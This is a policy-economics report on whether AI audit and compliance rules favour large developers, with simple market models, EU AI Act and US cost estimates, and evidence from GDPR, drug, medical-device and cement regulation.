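Suppose AI products cost nothing to supply and are worth anywhere from minus $50 to plus $100 to a customer, with every value equally common. Products with negative values do more harm than good. A certifier passes every product worth more than zero and publishes no scores. Customers will pay $50 for a certified product, because that is the average value of those that pass, and nothing for an uncertified one. The certifier can then charge almost $50 for the certificate, and sellers will pay because they cannot sell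 without it. The maker of a product worth $95 earns no more than the maker of one worth $5. An unknown firm that is better than the leaders can enter the market but cannot show that it is better.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, which would let the excellent firm charge for its quality. The theory assumes that sellers already know how good their products are, but an AI audit may uncover dangers the developer had missed, and that information is valuable in itself.

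Better information may also move profits between different kinds of AI firm. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a company that provides a large AI model and two smaller firms that adapt it for their own products. In this model, policies that increase competition over quality always benefit consumers, but raise the large provider's profits and lower those of the smaller firms. The study does not cover compliance costs, and because it includes only one large provider, it cannot show whether large model developers gain on their rivals. It suggests that a certificate that makes AI products easier to compare could benefit customers but reduce profits for the start-ups that sell those products.

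### Counting the firms in a simple market

A small model can combine fixed costs and trust. It assumes Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the price then settles at the level where customers buy the total. The price is P = a − Q, where a is the highest price any customer would pay and Q is the total quantity sold. Each unit costs c to supply, so a − c measures how attractive the market is. All firms are identical, and each pays K to enter and F to comply with the rule. For an AI developer, K would include the cost of training a model.

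First, each firm decides how much to sell. Call this quantity q. One more unit earns P − c, but it also lowers the price by 1 on each of the q units that the firm already sells. The firm stops expanding when the two effects balance, at P − c = q. With n firms the total is nq, so a − nq − c = q, and therefore:

q = (a − c) ÷ (n + 1)

Profit before fixed costs is the margin times the quantity. Both equal q, so the profit is q², or [(a − c) ÷ (n + 1)]².

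Firms then enter as long as this profit covers K + F. The number that can survive is the whole part of:

(a − c) ÷ √(K + F) − 1

With a − c = 12.5, K = 4 and no compliance cost, the formula gives 12.5 ÷ 2 − 1 = 5.25, so five firms enter. Each has 20 per cent of the market, so the HHI is 5 × 20² = 2,000. The table shows the results under different rules.

| Rule | a − c | F | Firms | HHI | Price above unit cost | Net profit per firm |
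|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 0 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.08 | 0.34 |
| Cheap | 12.5 | 0.04 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.08 | 0.30 |
| Moderate, no added trust | 12.5 | 1 | 4 | 2,500 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Expensive, no added trust | 12.5 | 5 | 3 | 3,333 | 3.13 | 0.77 |
| Moderate, with added trust | 16 | 1 | 6 | 1,667 | 2.29 | 0.22 |

The cheap rule adds 1 per cent to the cost of entry and changes only profits. No firm leaves until F exceeds about 0.34, the profit each of the five firms made without the rule. The expensive rule more than doubles the cost of entry and drives out two firms.

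Under the moderate rule, each of the four surviving firms pays 1 for compliance and still earns almost four times as much as before, which illustrates Hviid and Olczak's point. The gain comes entirely from the fifth firm's exit. But if F were 2, four firms would still survive and each would earn only 0.25, less than with no rule.

The last row assumes that certification makes every customer willing to pay 3.5 more per unit. Six firms then enter, even though each pays for compliance. Customers are better off, but the existing firms earn less than before, so they might oppose such a certificate.

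Ignoring the rounding to whole firms, certification increases the number of competitors if it raises a − c by a larger proportion than it raises √(K + F). With K = 4, a − c must rise by only 0.5 per cent to offset a compliance cost (F) of 0.04, but by about 12 per cent to offset a cost of 1 and 50 per cent to offset a cost of 5. The result therefore depends on the size of the compliance cost relative to the other costs of entry (K). When training a competitive model costs billions of dollars, a million-dollar audit will deter very few developers who could otherwise enter. If training became much cheaper, the same audit would deter more.

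The formula describes a market in which nobody has yet paid K. Firms that have already paid it cannot get it back by leaving, so they compare only F with their future profit. If the expensive rule took effect after five firms had entered, one would leave and four would stay, although only three would have entered if they had known about the rule. A new law may therefore discourage start-ups for years before any existing developer closes.

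### Unequal firms, thresholds and capture

A model with identical firms cannot show entrenchment in the full sense, because it has no leader. Suppose instead that customers will pay 2 more per unit for one famous firm's products. The other values are unchanged, with a − c = 12.5 for every other firm and K = 4. With no rule, the market now has room for the famous firm and three rivals.

| Rule | Firms | Famous firm's share of sales | Famous firm's net profit |
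|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 39% | 12.8 |
| All pay F = 1, no added trust | 3 | 47% | 16.4 |
| All pay F = 1, certificate halves the trust gap | 4 | 32% | 7.3 |
| All pay F = 1, certificate closes the trust gap | 5 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Only the famous firm pays F = 1 | 4 | 39% | 11.8 |

The same compliance cost can raise the leader's share to 47 per cent or reduce it to 20, depending on how far the safety certificate persuades customers to trust the other firms. Halving the gap in trust is enough to leave the leader worse off than with no rule. This assumes that the leader's advantage consists of trust. If it came from a better model or cheaper computing, a certificate would do little to reduce it, and the leader's share would be nearer to 47 per cent.

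The last row represents a size threshold, where only the famous firm pays. That firm loses 1 in profit but keeps its market share, because a fixed cost gives it no reason to sell less. A threshold thus removes the barrier for smaller firms without taking any customers from the leader. The calculation leaves out firms that hold back their growth to stay exempt, and customers who expect an audit even from exempt firms.

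Regulatory capture would change the compliance cost F, which has so far been fixed in the model. If the famous firm could set F for everyone and chose F = 9, no rival could survive, and the famous firm's profit would be about 40 instead of 12.8. Hviid and Olczak find more generally that a firm free to choose the size of the increase would raise fixed costs until it had no rivals. A monopoly certifier could also raise F through its fees, but it would lose business if it drove too many clients out of the market.

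Auditing may be less effective in a market with fewer developers. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 AI companies and 50 auditors to see which government payments would encourage thorough audits and safer behaviour. The payments were less effective when they concentrated the market around 10 AI companies, but concentrating the auditors in the same way made no difference.

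## How large are the costs beside the other costs of competing?

For a company that trains its own frontier models, an outside audit and the staff to support it would probably cost between 0.2 and 2 per cent of what the company already spends. A ten-person firm selling a high-risk AI product in Europe could spend about a tenth of its first-year budget on compliance, mostly on internal work. These are rough estimates, because neither the Illinois audit duty nor the EU's high-risk rules have taken effect yet. The figures in public debate are also forecasts, and people often quote them without the conditions they depend on.

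### Where "17 per cent" and "€400,000" come from

Both numbers derive from one study for the European Commission. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) assumed an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks the planned rules would create and estimated the minutes each would take. The total was 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Adding €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time gives €29,277, which is 17 per cent of €170,000.

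The €29,277 figure assumes that the developer does none of the work already. After subtracting what firms would do without a law, Renda and colleagues estimated the cost for 2025 at 11 per cent of the development cost. Their method assumes that the IT industry already does half the work, so a software company would pay about 8.6 per cent. But these percentages understate the burden, because they compare a cost that recurs every year with a one-off development cost of €170,000. Over four years the unadjusted bill would be €117,000, or 69 per cent of the development cost, although some tasks, such as reading the rules, would not recur.

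The 17 per cent figure became famous through a €31 billion estimate in a report by the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, which Mueller announced in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The estimate is 17 per cent of €182 billion, the sum of the higher forecasts of EU investment in AI for 2021 to 2025. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems. On the same investment forecasts, the original study's total cost for those five years is about €4.4 billion, including certification.

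The €400,000 comes instead from estimates of the cost of a quality management system, which providers of high-risk systems need. It is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and documenting products. Renda and colleagues took the estimates from Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described a medical-device firm with 100 employees. Such a firm would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year to set up a quality system, maintain it and get one product approved, if it had no system already. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought these estimates were the most realistic.

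For smaller firms, the study treats half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and assumes that even a tiny company needs one full-time employee to run the system. Its formula gives these first-year costs:

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €2,600–4,000 |

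According to Tech Monitor, the Center for Data Innovation applied the figure "up to €400,000" to businesses with up to 50 employees, but the study's highest figure for a firm that size is €319,000. CEPS suspected the Center of adding the highest set-up cost, €330,000, to a year's maintenance of €71,400. That criticism is not entirely fair, since the study does the same addition in its chapter on smaller firms. But CEPS was right that a company with an existing quality system would pay less. The study estimates €159,000 to €202,000 for such a company with 50 employees. Each further product would add only €13,000 to €37,500, which favours established software companies over new ones.

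Outside checks account for less than a third of the €400,000. Without the external audits and document review, the 100-person firm would still pay €187,300 to €287,300. Most providers under the final Act are in a similar position, because they assess their own products but still need a quality system. Most of the cost therefore comes from the safety and documentation rules themselves.

Later writing largely omits these conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites costs of up to €400,000 and 17 per cent as a reason firms might look for ways around the Act, but does not mention the quality system or the work firms already do.

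### Lower and higher estimates for Europe

The Commission's own figures were much lower. Haataja and Bryson (2022) report in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* that it expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for a typical €170,000 project. They call this 4 to 5 per cent, but it is about 4 per cent. An outside check would add €3,000 to €7,500 if the firm already had an audited quality system. The business using the product would pay another €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight.

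Haataja and Bryson found most of these estimates reasonable and in line with their practical experience, but warned that costs could become disproportionate if the law extended outside checks to more products. Haataja runs Saidot, which sells AI governance software, so she knows the work but also has a commercial interest in it. Their earlier paper, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticised the Commission's analysis and commented on the Center's.

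The dispute is partly about which costs a law causes. The Commission told Tech Monitor that companies already have to make their systems accurate and robust to sell them in competitive markets. Mueller replied that this would make the law unnecessary, and the Commission answered that the public could not depend on companies' goodwill. Both sides have a point, since the law would add little to a careful firm's costs and more to a careless firm's, as legislators presumably intended.

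Even the high estimates omit some costs. Renda and colleagues left out external legal advice and did not estimate the cost of delayed entry to the market. Most experts at one of their workshops also thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the employee who runs the quality system would cost about €125,000 a year.

Later industry estimates are higher. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (March 2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimated the initial cost for a 50-person firm at €320,000 to €600,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. The low end of that initial range is close to the 2021 study's upper figure for a firm of that size. *Making digital regulation work*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that complying through the EU's technical standards will cost smaller firms about €200,000 a year or more. It reports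 that roughly 35 standards are planned and that implementing just one can take six to twelve months.

The estimates for a small firm run from about €6,000 to €600,000. Much of this gap depends on whether the firm has to build a quality system from nothing. A new firm usually would, so the upper half of the range is the better guide for start-ups.

### What a frontier developer might pay

The price of an Illinois audit is still unknown, but it can be estimated roughly from hours and hourly rates. Renda and colleagues found that European certifiers charged €300 to €400 an hour, and assumed about 53 hours of checking for an average product. A frontier developer's auditor would need far more time. At $400 an hour, the $2 million fee assumed in the previous section would pay for 5,000 hours, or about three auditors working for a year. A 20,000-hour audit would cost $8 million.

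There are a few estimates for reporting duties. A proposed federal rule under President Biden would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three trade associations said the estimate was much too low.

Rinehart tried another method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He asked three language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Claude's estimate for the first year was 1,140 hours, more than three times the official figure. Grok's was 380, and ChatGPT's was 280, below the official figure. Rinehart concluded that officials may systematically underestimate compliance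 costs, but for this rule only Claude's estimate supports that.

The exercise is weak evidence. Nobody compared the answers with hours a real company had recorded, and Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". The official figure per company also depends on how many companies must report. If five had to report instead of 15, the same 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 each, close to Claude's answer. Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a government review that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

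*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the same method gave 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year of New York's RAISE Act and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. These estimates date from June 2025, before New York amended the law. At $200 an hour, the highest would come to $562,000, or 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. If the models' estimate were five times too low, the cost would still be only about half a per cent of revenue. The estimates count only hours, so they leave out outside fees and computing power for tests.

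State budget estimates for California's AB 1018 show how costs can grow with an organisation's size. The bill covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, and would require audits from 2030. The University of California's health system expected to pay $42 million at first and $24 million a year afterwards, while the State Controller's Office expected about $3.6 million over several years. The State Water Board feared that the bill might cover its Excel workbooks. A rule this broad can cost a large organisation more than a frontier audit would, because the organisation uses so many systems.

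### Compute, pay and capital

These sums are small beside the cost of building a frontier model. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes that a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when policymakers first proposed that threshold in 2023. The earlier calculation at $2 per chip-hour gave about $140 million. A $2 million audit would add 1.4 per cent to that. If a leading model needed ten times as many operations at the same price per operation, the run would cost $1.4 billion and the audit would add 0.14 per cent.

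Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, data, skilled staff and the chips used to answer customers' requests. Assuming a developer employs 500 researchers and engineers at an average of $1 million each in annual pay and shares, its payroll alone would be $500 million a year. Investors have financed these costs on an unusual scale. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026.

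Such costs explain much of why so few companies build frontier models. By the previous count, four American companies almost certainly meet both Illinois thresholds, and perhaps seven do in total. The market's HHI would be 2,500 if four firms shared it equally and about 1,430 if seven did. Actual shares are surely unequal, which raises the HHI, so the market for frontier models is probably highly concentrated by the American authorities' standard of above 1,800.

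The leaders' advantages also reinforce one another. A company with many customers can spend its revenue on the next model and spread the cost of training over more sales. Cloud companies such as Google already own data centres and can offer a new model to businesses that use their other products. Even without any audit rules, the leaders would keep these advantages, and a firm with $20 million could not train a frontier model at today's prices.

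It costs far less to compete below the frontier, because a start-up can adapt an existing model instead of training its own, so compliance takes a larger share of the budget. Compliance could also take a larger share of model developers' budgets if training became cheaper. If the cost of a training run fell from $140 million to $14 million, a $2 million audit would add 14 per cent to it instead of 1.4 per cent.

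### Four developers compared

The table below compares these costs with the budgets of four imaginary companies. The start-up has ten employees, adapts another company's model to screen job applicants in Europe, and assesses its own product. Its compliance cost comes from the 2021 study and includes the €29,277 for the technical requirements but not outside checks, converted at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. All other amounts are assumptions.

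| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending | Outside audit | Internal staff and tests | Total as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up adapting a model | $1 million | $2 million | None | $180,000–250,000 | 9–12% |
| Mid-size lab | $100 million | $400 million | $2 million | $4 million | 1.5% |
| Lab just above the Illinois threshold | $510 million | $1.5 billion | $2 million | $6 million | 0.5% |
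| Leading lab | $40 billion | $60 billion | $20 million | $80 million | 0.17% |

The internal costs assume 5 compliance staff and $2 million for tests at the smallest lab, 10 staff and $2 million at the mid-size lab, and 100 staff and $40 million at the leading lab, with each staff member costing $400,000. The leading lab's $20 million includes paying a licensed IVO, which the federal bill would require. The mid-size lab would need an audit under that bill, but not in Illinois.

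The leading lab pays far more than the others in dollars, yet its burden is about a ninth of the mid-size lab's as a share of spending. This is the fixed-cost disadvantage, but at 1.5 per cent it is unlikely to decide whether the mid-size lab survives. In the market model used earlier, a certificate would offset that cost if it raised the margin between customers' highest price and unit cost by only 0.7 per cent. The start-up would need an increase of 4 to 6 per cent. (Both figures treat one year's spending as the cost of entry.)

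The start-up has the heaviest burden even though it pays no outside auditor. It does not compete with the leading labs in training models, and may well be their customer. Its difficulties would mainly help established makers of hiring software, although a leading lab that sold a competing product could also benefit.

The conclusion about the labs depends on verification staying fairly cheap. If every cost were ten times higher, the mid-size lab would spend 15 per cent of its budget on compliance and the leading lab less than 2 per cent. Compliance costs have reached that level in other industries. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate by the bank HSBC that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year complying with financial crime rules, as much as a quarter of its American business's operating budget.

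Waiting for a check to finish can cost a developer more than the check itself. Renda and colleagues describe a French security certificate that costs €25,000 to €35,000 and takes about three months. In that time the start-up would spend $500,000, at least twice its yearly compliance bill, and the mid-size lab would spend $100 million. Not all of that would be wasted, since employees could work on the next product. Neither the Illinois audit nor the one in the federal bill delays a release, and avoiding a delay probably matters more to a smaller lab than the size of the fee.

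### Could AI do the compliance work?

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make many of these tasks much cheaper. AI agents could run safety tests, search for weaknesses in other models, watch for incidents, track changes in the law and draft reports to regulators. That would help small firms most in relative terms, because they could buy a service instead of hiring a specialist. They disagree about how much regulation AI needs in general, but both think automation reduces the conflict between safety and cost.

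AI could save a small firm most of the cost. Staff time makes up €23,777 of the study's €29,277 total, or 81 per cent. If AI cut that time by four-fifths, the total would fall to about €10,300, or from 17 per cent of the development cost to 6 per cent. For the mid-size lab, cutting staff costs by the same proportion and halving the testing bill would reduce the total from $6 million to $3.4 million. The auditor's $2 million would then be more than half of the total, unless auditors also used AI and passed on the savings.

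Automation would not lower every compliance cost. A law may require people to test a model themselves or impose a fixed waiting period, and software does not remove the expense of guards at a data centre. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore expect larger remaining costs than the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who predicts that automation will bring the cost of compliance close to zero. They also assume that the amount of regulation stays constant. If lawmakers responded to cheaper compliance by requiring more of it, firms might save nothing.

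There is some evidence that AI can already judge compliance documents. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 120 excerpts from the technical files of fictional high-risk systems. Three legal experts rated how likely each excerpt was to comply with one article of the EU AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten language models then did the same. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert rating on all but seven excerpts.

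Other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the median expert on 54 per cent of the excerpts and a lower one on only 2 per cent. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate overall. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other, and one excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Marino and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can read a compliance file, and a developer can write a good file about a dangerous system.

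*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) calls for software that continuously checks an AI system against the law and repairs any faults, because human reviewers cannot keep up with systems that change all the time. The software would need reliable information about the system, including data from outside suppliers. Checking such information without direct access to it remains an open research problem. Until that problem is solved, automation will reduce the cost of preparing evidence more than the cost of verifying it, and verification is an outside auditor's main job.

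A law that takes effect before good compliance tools exist imposes its full cost from the start. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a duty until automation makes it cheap. In their example, a law restricts the export of models that would help an untrained person make a pathogen. It takes effect only after the Secretary of Commerce finds that a tool can identify which models the law covers, with error rates of at most 1 per cent and at a price of at most $10,000 per evaluation. The tool must also be available to every regulated firm on fair terms.

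Such a clause would protect small developers better than a revenue threshold in one respect, since it limits the cost itself, not just the number of firms that pay it. But models could become able to help make pathogens before anyone builds a reliable test, and the law would then take effect too late. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that a few suppliers of compliance tools could charge high prices, and suggest that regulators might wait until several approved suppliers exist. If the leading AI developers were the main suppliers, smaller developers would be paying their competitors for the tools they need to comply.

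## What did mandatory rules do to competition in other industries?

Mandatory rules have favoured large firms in several industries, but the effect was often smaller, shorter-lived or harder to prove than people who cite these cases suggest. The evidence comes from economists' studies of the EU's data protection law, American drug approval and air-pollution rules for American cement plants, and from official figures on European medical devices. The harm to small firms was clearest where they needed approval before they could sell or build.

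### Data protection and the companies behind websites

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 to firms in the EU and to foreign firms that serve people there. These firms must secure personal data, record what they do with it and answer requests to see or delete it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, notes that the law affects more than 20 million firms and applies to firms of any size. It doesn't require firms to get a licence or an outside audit before they operate, or to be audited by outsiders afterwards, so it is a test of broad compliance duties alone.

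*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media tools. The sample combined the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, about 27,000 different sites in total. A program opened each homepage through a French connection and recorded which suppliers the browser contacted. It did this once in the two days before the law took effect and 13 more times by December 2018.

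Within a week, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, or by 15 per cent. Sites tended to keep the biggest ones. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of the two, it kept Google in 98.9 per cent of cases. The HHI for all suppliers rose from 146 to 171. Both are far below the American threshold of 1,800, because the calculation treats hundreds of suppliers with different jobs as one market and each site uses several at once. In the narrower market for visitor statistics, which Google Analytics dominates, the HHI rose from 4,116 to 4,355.

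Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Without them, the overall index would have fallen from 46 to 43. Both companies lost customers, and the share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78 to 72 per cent, but their competitors lost a larger share of their own customers.

The index rose by 25 points both among sites with a consent tool and among sites without one. This suggests that large firms did not gain for the reason economists had predicted, which was that people more readily consent to names they recognise. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the websites, as business customers, chose the large suppliers, perhaps because those suppliers were better or seemed legally safer. An AI start-up could face the same problem if a hospital decided that the easiest way to satisfy a new rule was to buy from a famous laboratory.

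The size of the fines may have added to the effect. Sites with only a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors gained little from them but risked just as large a fine. The EU AI Act also links its maximum fines to worldwide revenue, but sets lower limits for small companies.

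### Did the concentration last?

By the end of 2018 the average site used slightly more suppliers than before the law, and the overall HHI had returned to 146. Advertising, which regulators had criticised most, remained 6.3 per cent more concentrated. On these figures, most of the leaders' gain disappeared in about six months.

There are reasons to doubt that. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the law and no clean comparison group, since American sites with European visitors also changed their behaviour. Websites' use of suppliers had grown by about 6 per cent in the previous year, so a return to the old level could still be below what it would have reached without the law. Regulators also enforced the law weakly and did not fine anyone over websites' cookies until December 2020. Some sites may have gone back to their old suppliers after seeing that sites that had kept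 theirs were not punished. A strictly enforced rule might have had a longer effect.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) supports the short-run finding. Every supplier in its data lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Johnson and colleagues used different data, so the initial rise in concentration is unlikely to be an accident of measurement.

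A longer study, *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026), compared websites covered by the law with sites outside its scope and found that the law removed about four trackers per website, or 15 per cent. According to HEC Paris, Miller's business school, the study followed nearly 30,000 sites until 20 months after the law took effect. The number of trackers fell again after the French regulator fined Google €50 million in 2019, and then rebounded. So the GDPR probably held down the number of suppliers for longer than six months. The study counted trackers but did not measure concentration, so whether the leaders also kept their extra share is unknown. It also found only a limited effect on advertising trackers, which fits poorly with the large early fall that Johnson and colleagues saw in that category.

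The small market for privacy-compliance tools became much more concentrated during 2018. Websites more than doubled their use of these tools, and the HHI among their sellers rose from 3,825 to 5,985. A rule can evidently create a dominant supplier of compliance tools even where its effect on the regulated industry fades.

### The missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) make the most dramatic claim about the GDPR in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so the loss included apps that people wanted. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the benefit consumers get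 from apps would eventually fall by about a third.

However, Google was also removing outdated apps and apps without a privacy policy at the time, having announced new technical requirements the previous December. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that 116,654 apps vanished on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR applied, and about half a million more had gone by the end of April. Apple's store, where the GDPR also applied, had no sudden drop. It lost about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, roughly continuing an earlier decline. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and decided that the dates did not fit, but according to the critique they missed this clean-up.

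That makes "a third" unusable as an estimate of how many apps the GDPR eliminated, though the law may still have eliminated some. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

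The fall in new apps may matter more for competition than the exits, since a rule can deter newcomers without closing any existing firm. But Google's stricter app review could also have reduced entry. Neither figure shows which developers gained, because the leaders' share does not necessarily rise when a store has fewer apps.

### Costs and profits by size of firm

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) had a better comparison group. It used a large cloud-computing provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms operating only in the EU with American firms in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data than the American ones and used 15 per cent less computing.

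They used a model of how firms combine data and computing to estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22 per cent rise in the cost of data. The rise was 29 per cent for the fifth of firms with the fewest employees and 14 per cent for the fifth with the most.

Data is only a small part of most firms' costs, though. For the average software company, more expensive data raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3 per cent. Those two inputs make up about 11.8 per cent of its total costs, so the total rose by:

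5.3% × 0.118 ≈ 0.6%

In manufacturing, the increase was less than 0.1 per cent. If small and large software companies depend equally on data, the difference between the smallest and largest fifths is only about 0.3 per cent of total costs. A gap of that size seems unlikely to drive many firms out of the market.

But Demirer and colleagues measured only costs that grow with the amount of data. They left out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, which, according to economic theory, should hurt small firms most. They also excluded multinational companies, including the technology giants. To estimate costs, they assumed that without the law, European firms' use of computing would have followed the American trend.

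Profits do reflect fixed costs. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, examined about 277,000 firms with patents in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. To avoid confusing the GDPR with other events in Europe, their main analysis used only firms outside the EU and compared industries that sell a lot to European consumers with industries that sell little. Profits fell by 2.1 per cent at the technology firms most exposed to the European market, while sales did not change. Across all the industries together they found no significant effect. (These results replace higher ones. Frey and Presidente, in *The GDPR effect*, an earlier summary of their research, had reported an average fall of 8 per cent in profits and 2 per cent in sales.)

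Frey and Presidente's results by firm size depend on how they define a small firm. When size is measured by number of employees, the fall in profits was about 2 percentage points larger for small firms. When it is measured by assets, small firms lost profits and large ones had no significant loss. When it is measured by sales, there was no difference. The database contains too many large, old and productive firms, so even its small firms are probably not typical of small businesses. Frey and Presidente do not claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the losses.

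They also found no significant effect from 2019 onwards, which would make sense if most of the expense was a one-off purchase of new computer systems. But the data for those years are thin, with about half the usual number of observations in 2019 and almost none in 2020.

The GDPR studies therefore provide fairly good evidence that a unit of compliance cost small firms more than large ones, but much weaker evidence on whether this changed who dominates a market.

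### Drugs and medical devices

American drug law is the classic example of approval before sale. Until 1962, a company could sell a new medicine after a set waiting period unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Amendments passed that year required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to wait for the agency's approval. The economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

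Regulation was not the only possible cause. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries, and companies in many countries became more cautious after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. To account for this, Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American drug companies with British ones, which worked under looser rules, and looked at large and small American companies separately. Research became far less productive at the smaller American companies. It declined less at the largest, which gained more from reduced competition than they lost in research. Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this result, but the result does not show that the large companies sought the rule for that reason.

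The comparison is imperfect because Britain was also introducing drug controls in these years, so Thomas compared stricter regulation with lighter regulation. The rise of small biotechnology firms from the 1980s also complicates the result. These firms became a major source of new drugs, often by licensing them to large companies that could pay for the final trials. Small inventors could still enter the industry under the approval rules, but the rules left many of them dependent on the incumbents to reach patients.

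In Europe, private certifiers called "notified bodies", which governments authorise to check products against the law, decide whether most medical devices can go on sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, required more clinical evidence and made manufacturers obtain new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years. The notified bodies also had to requalify.

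The result was a backlog of applications. When the European Commission proposed a longer transition period in January 2023, it reported that nearly 23,000 certificates issued under the old rules had still been valid in spring 2022, and that most would expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates. Only 36 notified bodies had qualified to issue them. At that pace, the Commission expected about 7,000 new certificates by May 2024, less than a third of the number manufacturers might need. The EU then postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

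A shortage of certifiers is especially hard on small manufacturers. A large company with hundreds of products is a valuable client and usually has a long relationship with its certifier, while a new company may struggle to find one that will take its application. In 2022, the EU's coordination group of national device regulators urged certifiers to keep capacity available for small firms and first-time applicants. Many manufacturers told their trade association, MedTech Europe, that they planned to withdraw products from the European market.

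These figures show that certification was slow and certifiers were scarce, but they do not measure market concentration. A large manufacturer that drops an old device may even create an opportunity for a specialist. MedTech Europe also wanted looser rules, so its members had a reason to emphasise withdrawals. Still, the EU postponed its own law because too few certifiers could do the work, which is stronger evidence of the shortage than a survey of the firms that had to pay for certification.

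### The cost of building a cement plant

Cement is heavy and expensive to transport, so a handful of plants usually supply each region. In 1990, amendments to America's Clean Air Act imposed stricter permits and emission controls. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) estimated their effect on competition by modelling how cement companies decide when to build, expand or close a plant. The amendments mainly raised the sunk cost of entry, which is the money a newcomer has to spend before selling anything and cannot recover by leaving.

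Ryan estimated the resulting loss to producers and consumers at between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Consumers bore it, because fewer new plants meant less competition and higher prices. A conventional estimate of compliance costs would miss that loss. It would also suggest that the rule hurt existing producers, because it counts only their expenses, when the absence of new competitors left them better off.

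The result depends heavily on the model. The amendments applied throughout the United States, so Ryan had no unregulated American plants to compare with, and anything else that discouraged construction after 1990 could look like an effect of the law. His estimate also leaves out the health benefits of cleaner air, which could easily have justified the loss of competition.

For AI, the timing of compliance costs matters most. The Illinois audit requirement applies only after a developer has $500 million in revenue, so a newcomer can start selling without paying for an audit. A rule that required every developer to build a secure data centre before training a large model would be much more like the cement case.

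### Why medium-sized firms can have the heaviest burden

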